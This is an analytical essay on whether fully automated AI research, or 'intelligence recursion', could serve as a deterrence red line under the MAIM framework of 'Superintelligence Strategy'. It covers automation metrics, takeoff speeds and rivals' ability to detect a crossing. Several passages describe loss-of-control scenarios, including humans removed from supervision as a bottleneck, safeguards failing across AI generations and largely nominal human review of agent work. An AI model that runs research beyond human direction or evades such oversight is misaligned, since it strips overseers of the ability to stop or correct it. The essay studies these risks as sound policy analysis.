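# Intelligence Recursion as a Red Line in "Superintelligence Strategy"

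## What the paper claims about fully automated AI research

An intelligence recursion is AI research and development that runs without people, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation, which then designs the one after it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence around this idea. They argue that a state running a recursion at full speed could come to dominate every other state, or could lose control of what it had made, and that rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the attempt. That would make recursion a red line, an act that a state has said or implied it will respond to.

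Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the paper in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Their strategy covers deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and keeping a country competitive, but recursion matters mainly to deterrence. The worry about recursion is much older than the paper. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Hendrycks traced the point back to Alan Turing in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). The newer part of the argument is about how other states would react.

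### What counts as a recursion

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R ...". The key word is "fully". A laboratory whose engineers direct AI agents that write nearly all the code is still doing AI-assisted research, because people choose the problems and decide what to do with the results.

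Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them described a similar path from assistance to autonomy. AI tools first speed up human researchers, then handle pieces of a project alone while people keep control of the overall direction, and eventually carry out whole research cycles. Only the last stage is a recursion as "Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term. That stage had not arrived by May 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that he did not expect it that year. He did think that a model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a non-frontier model.

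The recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind resembles a research institute, with many copies of an AI working in parallel on a successor. This differs from the common picture of "recursive self-improvement," in which one program rewrites its own code.

An intelligence explosion is one possible result of a recursion. It happens if the recursion runs fast enough, without levelling off, for AI to far surpass human abilities. Other writers combine the two concepts. Field and colleagues, for example, gave their interviewees a definition of an intelligence explosion that includes independence from human intervention. The distinction matters for deterrence because a state could start a recursion that levels off after modest gains, and its rivals would have to decide whether to respond before anyone knew how far it would go.

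"Superintelligence Strategy" imagines a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it would be equivalent to a million human researchers. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, so the imagined workforce is about 5,000 times as large.

Yet "Superintelligence Strategy" bases its case on a speedup of only ten times, enough to fit a decade of AI progress into a year. That caution seems right, since a million researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. A tenfold speedup is also possible even if the pace of research grows much more slowly than the workforce. Suppose the pace is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to some power. A power of 1 would mean that doubling the researchers doubles the pace, but with 5,000 times the workforce, a power of 0.27 is enough for a tenfold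 speedup (5,000^0.27 ≈ 10). This rough calculation is not from the paper, and it fails if a shortage of chips caps progress regardless of the number of researchers.

### The argument in five steps

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into these:

1. A recursion is the likeliest route to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
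2. If the state running the recursion keeps control, it threatens its rivals with a strategic monopoly: one state's complete and lasting dominance over all others, nuclear powers included.
3. If that state loses control, so that people can no longer direct or stop the system, the result threatens everyone.
4. Rivals are able to disable the project before it gets that far.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to disable it, and the threat will deter.

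Recursion comes at the start of this chain and explains how a small lead could become a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could pull away, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a state which unlocked recursion could scale up its research so steeply that the old gap would no longer be informative. At the tenfold speed given in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that starts its recursion six months before its rival makes about five years' worth of progress before the rival begins.

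As evidence that this is more than speculation, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Such plans are stronger evidence of intent than of feasibility, and researchers disagree about whether a recursion would work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. The sample probably leans towards those who take the idea seriously, because the 25 came from 182 invited researchers, some of whom the interviewers found by searching for publications on recursive self-improvement. Critics such as François Chollet hold that diminishing returns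 would stop any rapid runaway.

The claim about strategic monopoly depends on what a superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence. Today, under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), a nuclear power that attacks another expects the victim to retaliate with whatever weapons survive. In the interview, Hendrycks gave two examples of how AI could undermine MAD, by making the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines and by providing a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) concedes that a monopoly probably requires undermining MAD and calls this "a high bar". I think the premise survives this concession, because rivals could feel threatened without being sure that MAD would be undermined. In an example from Hendrycks and Khoja, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would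 not reassure Russia.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter digest of the paper, argues that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. A rival therefore has a reason to object without first settling the long dispute over whether people can control such a system. The risk of losing control also gives allies a reason to object, even those who would happily accept the state's dominance.

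### Why the authors expect control to fail

Hendrycks and his co-authors treat loss of control as the default outcome of a recursion at full speed, partly because of its pace. If AI researchers work at 100 times human speed, they do nearly two years' worth of human research in the week a supervisor takes to review a design. Supervision is then the slowest step, and anyone in a hurry will want to remove it. One professor told Field and colleagues that at this stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to take people out by all means. Each generation of AI also differs from the last, so a safeguard that worked for one may not work for the next. A failure may be permanent, because people can't repair a system they can no longer stop.

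The other part of the reason is competition. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance of this at about three in a million. "Superintelligence Strategy" contrasts that figure with the double-digit percentages that states racing for superintelligence might tolerate. Even 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Presumably, a leader who sees defeat by a rival as hardly better than catastrophe will accept a large chance of catastrophe to avoid defeat, and every pause for a safety check gives the rival time.

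The authors think the danger comes from the conditions of the race as well as from the technology, and they do not rule out recursion permanently. Their conclusion allows a later, slower attempt, supervised by several states, "in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight". Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the benefits would also have to be clearly shared, and that all this would come "much later on". The exception fits a little awkwardly with a definition that requires full autonomy, though presumably the supervisors would watch the research and be able to stop it without doing any of it themselves. Because the exception also changes what a red line would have to forbid, outsiders would need to know whether a recursion was under way, who had agreed to it and how fast it was running.

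### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A "maiming attack" is any attack that disables or degrades a rival's AI project. The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals act before the feared event, when a project starts to look like an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

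The possible responses form an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and moves through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacentres, which the authors consider probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. The ladder lets a state show growing alarm through limited steps and gives the other side chances to back down. For the same reason, the authors want states to announce their ladders clearly, build datacentres away from cities so that attacks on them would not spill over into the cities, and let rivals inspect AI projects. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to secure inspections.

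On balance, "Superintelligence Strategy" is best read as a conditional forecast with proposals attached. It predicts that once governments take superintelligence seriously, they will want to sabotage each other's attempts at it, and it proposes ways to make the result less dangerous. The proposals could fail even if the forecast is right. The paper answers the charge of warmongering by saying that it describes the attacks states may resort to and does not advocate them. That is true of the attacks but less true of the regime around them, since Hendrycks and Khoja write openly of what MAIM "recommends" and "advocates". A curator on the forum where Hendrycks announced the paper admired its candour but complained that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing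 where the world might be later, and was not saying that China already thought in these terms.

### How recursion became a "red line"

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the phrase "red line" only once, in a heading about releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of AI models with expert-level skill in virology. The phrase does not appear in the passages on recursion or MAIM, and the passages on deterrence use the looser term "destabilizing AI projects".

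The paper itself still links recursion to deterrence, in a chart near the end that pairs the hazard of "loss of recursion control" with MAIM as the remedy. The "red line" label came within weeks of the paper's publication in March 2025, when Hendrycks called a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research "an example red line" in a post on X. David Abecassis quotes the post in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published that April by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI. He faults the paper for leaving its red line imprecise. In September Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does specify useful red lines, giving recursion as an example, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. Their reply is fair in that the paper plainly singles out recursion as something to prevent, but the paper does not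 specify which step by a rival would bring a response.

The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, already included a similar red line: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This rule is reasonably clear for developers, but it would do little to restrain states, since a government seeking dominance could comply fully by approving its own recursion. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency.

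### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis offers the most usable test of whether recursion could serve as the red line Hendrycks wants. It draws on general writing about deterrence, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, and Abecassis illustrates its terms with Taiwan. There the unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack, the red line is the start of one, and the threat is American military intervention and severe economic damage. The red line is implicit because Washington keeps its policy ambiguous. For AI, the unwanted action is a project that upsets the balance of power, and recursion is the proposed red line.

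The verdict in the MIRI essay is that MAIM as written falls short, above all for want of a clear line that rivals can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja would resist a simple pass or fail, since they think MAIM useful even against a state that presses on, if it slows that state down or pushes it towards safer methods. The conditions are still a fair test for the stronger claim that the threat deters. In plain words, they are:

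1. A state cannot do what its rivals fear without crossing the red line.
2. The rivals can tell when it crosses.
3. The rivals can make clear to it where the line is.
4. The state believes that its rivals are able to carry out their threat.
5. The state believes that they are willing to, whatever the cost to themselves.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state could hope to gain.
7. The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits when they decide.

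## Deciding what counts as crossing the line

A state that wants to forbid its rivals from pursuing an intelligence recursion has to tell them what it is forbidding. A ban on "fully autonomous AI research" is easy to understand, but almost any human involvement makes research less than fully autonomous, so a rival could come very close to full autonomy and still comply.

### What "fully autonomous" leaves out

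Read literally, the definition does not cover a project in which AIs design each new generation and an official approves every step without reading it, even though the research would proceed the same way without the official. Hendrycks and his co-authors presumably mean to include such a project, but that requires testing whether people influence the research, which is much harder than checking whether someone approved it. Anthropic's staff still direct its research, but automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company released in September. Whoever draws the line would have to decide whether this is sensible triage or nominal oversight.

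A laboratory that is 90% automated also falls outside the definition. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. A state could automate everything except those few decisions and never cross the line.

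The definition also excludes a model that could do the research but that nobody has yet assigned to it. This case may worry a rival most, since the developer would only have to decide to start and allocate the chips.

### The salami-tactics objection

Using salami tactics means approaching a forbidden act in steps that are each too small to justify a response. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis thinks AI research is vulnerable to them because the speedup AI gives researchers will "increase smoothly over time". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that recursive self-improvement is "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line. He imagines the United States slowly adding computing power and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a clear break that would prompt it to act.

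Abecassis adds that a laboratory can get closer to automated research without aiming for it. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, because so much of that research is programming. A rival that objected to the model's research ability would therefore have to object to an ordinary commercial programming product. He reads "Superintelligence Strategy" as promising the benefits of safe AI progress without escalation, and doubts that such a broad line would allow this.

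A red line can still work when the quantity it limits rises smoothly. Speed limits do, because drivers and police agree on the unit and have instruments to measure it. The objection is strongest if states lack an agreed measure of automation, or if every number on the scale looks equally arbitrary. The figures that companies published in 2026 allow a partial test of both conditions.

### Which percentage would be a crossing?

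The most direct measure is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude performs, published in the company's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

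According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

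Claude did the grading, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum, notes that outside verification would require companies to share a method, and a third party or another company's model to check the grader. Even so, grading error alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rise also slightly weakens the salami objection, since a rival that checked only twice a year would have seen a large jump.

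None of these numbers gives a natural crossing point. Under the definition in "Superintelligence Strategy", the line is crossed when the share of work done with full autonomy, which stood at zero, reaches 100%. If AI led every task in the laboratory but none was fully autonomous, that share would still be zero, even though people would do very little besides supervise and rivals would face most of the danger they wanted to prevent.

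One could instead choose a percentage by how much it speeds up research. Suppose AIs finish their share of the work instantly, while people do the rest one task after another at their old pace. If the AIs' share is *f*, the whole job takes 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). A share of 26% gives a speedup of 1.35, 50% gives 2, and 90% gives 10. On these assumptions, a laboratory that is 90% automated could reach the tenfold pace on which "Superintelligence Strategy" bases its argument, without being fully autonomous.

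A 90% line is therefore more defensible than a 100% line, but it still isn't safe. The formula ignores AI's help with tasks people still lead, so the tenfold pace could arrive earlier. A chip shortage could also delay it. The percentages should measure shares of working time, because a laboratory could change the share of task categories just by dividing its tasks differently.

The formula also shows why small steps become more dangerous as automation advances. Going from 26% to 36% automation would raise the pace by about 16%, while going from 80% to 90% would double it. A state that had let several ten-point rises pass without complaint would find it awkward to object to the next one, even though it would matter more than the earlier ones.

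### Capability before use

Abecassis considers moving the line back, from deploying automated researchers to developing models that could do the job. This would cover the model held in reserve and give rivals more time, but he finds three problems with it. Models' abilities advance broadly, as with programming. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even in a narrow field. They can also extend a model's abilities considerably after its main training, so a model that tests below the line in March may test above it in June without a new training run that anyone could object to.

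The last problem also affects a recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan values loss, which is a single number, as a research tool. But it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in how much AI research they can do.

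*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, suggests a more direct test: stopping when AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already tracks this kind of "time horizon". The post concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. But it cites a doubling time of about three and a half months, so choosing one month instead would bring the line forward by only about three and a half months.

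The bigger difficulty is measurement. The full title of METR's November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A red line based on time horizons would be least reliable as models approached it.

### A measured speedup

Companies have tended to set their own thresholds by the pace of research, which is useful because it is close to what rivals fear. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model would reach it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by producing a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

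The post of May 2026 argues that both come too late. If "several months" means six, a laboratory working at five times the old pace would make 30 months of progress before the threshold applied (the post rounds this to about three years), and more if the pace kept rising. The post also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 safety report. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without them.

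The threshold does look late as a rule for a company. But the waiting period is useful because one unusually fast release could be luck, and a false alarm does much more harm if the response is sabotage than if it is a pause. Anthropic has used a twofold speedup as its threshold, which would give an earlier warning but is easier to confuse with noise.

Whether Anthropic reached a twofold line in 2026 depends on whether the line concerns total progress or only the part due to AI. In August, Anthropic's risk report put the effect of AI assistance at less than a doubling, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building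 AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is below the line.

The uncertainty is wider than that gap. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival state could pick almost any number in the range.

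People who agree on how much more productive AI makes researchers can still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the observed gain is fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, whereas the essay's guess is that five times would be enough. A laboratory with a fourfold gain would therefore be close to the line by the essay's guess but far from it by Anthropic's estimate.

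### Chips, datacentres and closed loops

Abecassis would prefer not to measure research at all and to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Both are physical, so a state could set a numerical limit on them. Delaney's scenario of gradual growth would still be possible below the limit, but the limit would be clear. Such a line would stop or delay advanced AI altogether, including harmless uses, and Abecassis acknowledges the lost benefits. Both leading powers would also have to give up an industry they are racing to build, whereas under the recursion line they would give up only one way of using it. A state that thinks superintelligence can be made safely, or that it is winning, has little reason to agree.

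The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to preserve the distinction between ordinary and dangerous AI development. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. To assess a configuration, one could look at how a laboratory connects its systems, for instance whether the same AI proposes a change to its successor, makes the change and judges the result. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

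虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay published in July, sets out a detailed scheme with five levels. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audit. At the top level, the essay would prohibit unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement and require joint international evaluation of any experiment. It would also divide the evaluation of changes so that no single system could complete the whole improvement cycle. One essay is weak evidence of Beijing's policy, but its resemblance to the exception in "Superintelligence Strategy" for a slow, supervised recursion suggests that both sides would understand the idea.

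A rule about closed loops fits the danger better than a percentage does, but it is easier to evade than a limit on chips. A laboratory can reorganise its software quickly, and could hand evaluation to a second AI that is separate in name only.

### The case for an ambiguous line

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a line this exact. They see deterrence as shaping how a rival perceives risk, using tools that include precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. Their main example is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain behaviour without a precise definition. Tax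 law largely avoids such words, and they consider it especially fragile. Presumably this is because people can see exactly how to get around an exact rule, which is the weakness that salami tactics exploit.

"Superintelligence Strategy" considers "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, too vague a threshold to shape anyone's expectations, but holds that a full recursion clearly warrants disruption. For particular developments between ordinary research and a full recursion, states would keep discussing how they would respond. If talks failed, early and limited escalation would signal to the rival that it had crossed a line. If recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, the same inspections and dialogue could support earlier lines with wider margins.

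Delaney, who raised the objection, finds this reply somewhat persuasive. No published rule specifies what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. He still estimates about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected to be disempowered otherwise.

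The reply answers the claim that a vague line cannot deter at all. It is a weaker answer to salami tactics, because the examples differ from recursion. An attack that blacks out a country is sudden and obvious to its victim. Attackers also have no ordinary business that gradually brings them closer to such an attack, whereas an AI company approaches recursion simply by improving its products. Delaney observes that cyberattacks below the catastrophic level are already normal, so the ambiguous threat seems to have prevented the worst attacks while allowing many smaller ones. That is a problem for recursion, where small steps may add up to the very act the threat is meant to prevent.

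The comparison with law has a similar gap. "Reasonable" works because a court decides disputed cases and both parties have to accept its ruling. The United States and China would have to settle such cases through dialogue, and a state that was ahead would have strong reason to keep the talks inconclusive. Early escalation could break the deadlock, but only if the escalating state had already decided which step crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say whether a laboratory where AI leads 26% of the work should prompt a protest, or whether one at 60% should prompt covert sabotage. Each government would have to decide that privately, and its rival would find out where the line was only after crossing it.

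## Detecting the crossing in time to respond

Even after a government decides which step towards an intelligence recursion it would not tolerate, it has to find out when a rival takes that step, probably against the rival's wishes. It must find out early enough for a response to matter, and how early that is depends on how fast a recursion would run.

### How fast a recursion would run

Hendrycks predicted in his X post that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". In the MIRI essay, Abecassis replied that others find it plausible that a recursion would go much faster, too fast for rivals to identify and respond to in time. Hendrycks and Khoja, who take him to mean days to weeks, answered that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at "months to years", which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Abecassis also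 argues that a state has little margin for error if it waits until automated researchers are at work, because that is as long as it can possibly wait. This argument depends less on the speed of the recursion.

The published forecasts mostly support Hendrycks and Khoja on speed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from 2025, considers vast improvement over months to years, driven mainly by better software rather than more chips. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortens that time by however much the AIs available at each stage would speed up the work.

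Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, usually written *r*. Suppose automated researchers make AI software 10% better, and the better software makes them productive enough to add a further gain of *r* times 10%. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to about 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. For example, an *r* of 0.5 gives gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to about 20%. If *r* is above 1, each gain is bigger than the one before, and progress speeds up until it nears some limit.

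In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant and give *r* a median of 1.2. They estimate an initial speedup from full automation of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They conclude there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

A laboratory could start at eight times the old pace and still fall well short of a decade's progress in a year, because the easier improvements run out. In its report, the research group Forethought says that achieving the full decade would require software to have room to become more than ten billion times as efficient, and the returns to research to stay favourable until close to that limit. Forethought considers this combination plausible but unlikely. By this estimate, the tenfold speedup that "Superintelligence Strategy" presents as the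 modest case is ambitious.

Rivals would have reason to fear even a recursion that never ran away. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog essay, describes an Alignment Forum note that assumes an *r* of 0.7 and no added computing power, yet estimates 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. The baseline for that figure is research by people alone. Partial automation will already have made many of the easier gains by then, which lowers the figure to about 2.5 years. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives a slightly lower result. His best guesses make software progress 3.3 times as fast, and if software accounts for half of all AI progress, the total pace roughly doubles (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3 ≈ 2.1). He assumes that computing power keeps growing at a constant exponential rate, so a shortage of new chips would presumably lower his figure further.

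The main reason to expect a cap is the limited supply of chips for experiments. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck, but still thought progress could be 2 to 20 times as fast. The sample is very small, and later work has not settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts who "disagree wildly" about the speedup and about what might block the feedback loop.

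None of these central estimates is close to days or weeks. But they range from about twofold to about tenfold, and a rival's chances of responding in time are very different at the two ends.

### An illustration with a three-month lead

A leader might start a recursion when it is three months ahead of a rival that needs six months to notice, decide and act. If the rival keeps working at the ordinary pace during those six months, a tenfold speedup gives the leader 60 months of ordinary progress to the rival's 6, and the lead grows to 57 months (3 + 60 − 6). With a twofold speedup, the lead grows to only 9 months (3 + 12 − 6).

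More generally, if *s* is the speedup and *d* is the delay in months, the lead becomes 3 + (*s* − 1) × *d*. The table gives the result in months of ordinary progress.

| Rival acts after | Twofold speedup | Threefold speedup | Tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 months | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 6 months | 9 | 15 | 57 |
| 12 months | 15 | 27 | 111 |

Nobody knows how big a lead would be decisive. If a government decided that it could tolerate a 12-month lead, it would have nine months to respond at a twofold speedup, four and a half at threefold and one at tenfold. Delaney describes the same trade-off without numbers. He says a very fast takeoff may catch China unaware, while a very slow one may never give the United States a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff over months to years probably gives China time to notice and respond. The red line is therefore most useful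 at moderate speeds, where the rival has a strong reason to act and time to do so.

The illustration assumes a constant speedup, so it understates the rival's disadvantage if the recursion accelerates and overstates it if the recursion levels off. It also assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's work. Delaney points out that a rival that can steal models well into an intelligence explosion might never fall far behind, although China has fewer chips to run them on.

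The three-month starting gap is close to the one Raschka (2026) calculated for December 3, 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), as scored on a capabilities index, and found the first publicly available proprietary model to match its score. The open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before December 3. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and by this measure it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

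These figures compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, so they are only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. They leave out Chinese models whose weights are not public. They also leave out unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and a recursion would probably begin with one. This imprecision hardly affects the illustration, which depends far more on the speedup and the delay. A starting gap of four months instead of three would only change the 57 to 58.

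### What a rival could observe

Jason Ross Arnold thinks rivals would struggle to detect a crossing at all. He gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

The easiest things to observe are poor proxies for progress. Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the best single guide to AI capabilities, citing a correlation of over 95% between the two. Satellites can also find an undeclared datacentre. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1 as a counterexample. This Chinese model from January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. He wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, model architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as computing power.

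Arnold's objection is stronger for recursion than for AI progress in general. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates without any new computing power. A company could start a recursion by moving chips from customer service to internal research, and its datacentres would look the same from above. The evidence would be inside the company, in how it allocates its chips and what work its staff still do, which an inspector would need to check anyway if recursion were defined by full autonomy.

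The second problem Arnold raises is speed. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff in minutes, hours or days. The estimates above are far slower, but even a slower recursion could advance faster than observers can assess it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic three weeks after the company announced that it had started giving METR inside access. At a tenfold speedup, a laboratory would make about seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

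The third difficulty is that development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. Foreign spies would have to watch many of them, though lax security makes the job easier. Chinese laboratories are probably harder for American agencies to infiltrate, although the models that Chinese firms publish reveal something about their progress. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that frontier development still requires enormous datacentres, so a recursion could not be spread across very many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted verification to help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools may arrive too late.

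The last problem is that espionage is itself a provocative remedy. A spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its research, and the laboratory's government can't easily tell which the spy came to do. It may respond by tightening secrecy or by spreading disinformation that makes the laboratory's progress look slower. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories, so that rivals can see in. But a weakness that lets in a foreign intelligence service may let in others too, so this policy would be hard to defend alongside the nonproliferation part of "Superintelligence Strategy", which recommends strong information security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

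Even good intelligence would not be enough if leaders misread it. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. They might have accurate reports of an American recursion and still conclude that it was nothing to worry about.

### False alarms and missed crossings

Arnold gives an example of each kind of error. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and may provoke retaliation. In a missed crossing, American agencies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

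Reducing missed crossings means accepting more false alarms, because any evidence threshold low enough to catch every recursion will also catch some ordinary projects. A government that wants to minimise expected harm should act when the probability that a rival has started a recursion exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed crossing. If it considers a missed crossing nine times as bad, it should act at a probability of just 10%. Nine out of ten attacks launched at exactly that probability would hit a project that had not crossed the line. These numbers are only illustrative, but describing a missed crossing as the end of national independence is dangerous because the worse a missed crossing sounds, the more false alarms a government will accept.

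Fear of the other side's errors makes this worse. Arnold imagines each state concluding that it should attack first, because its rival will attack if it suspects a breakthrough.

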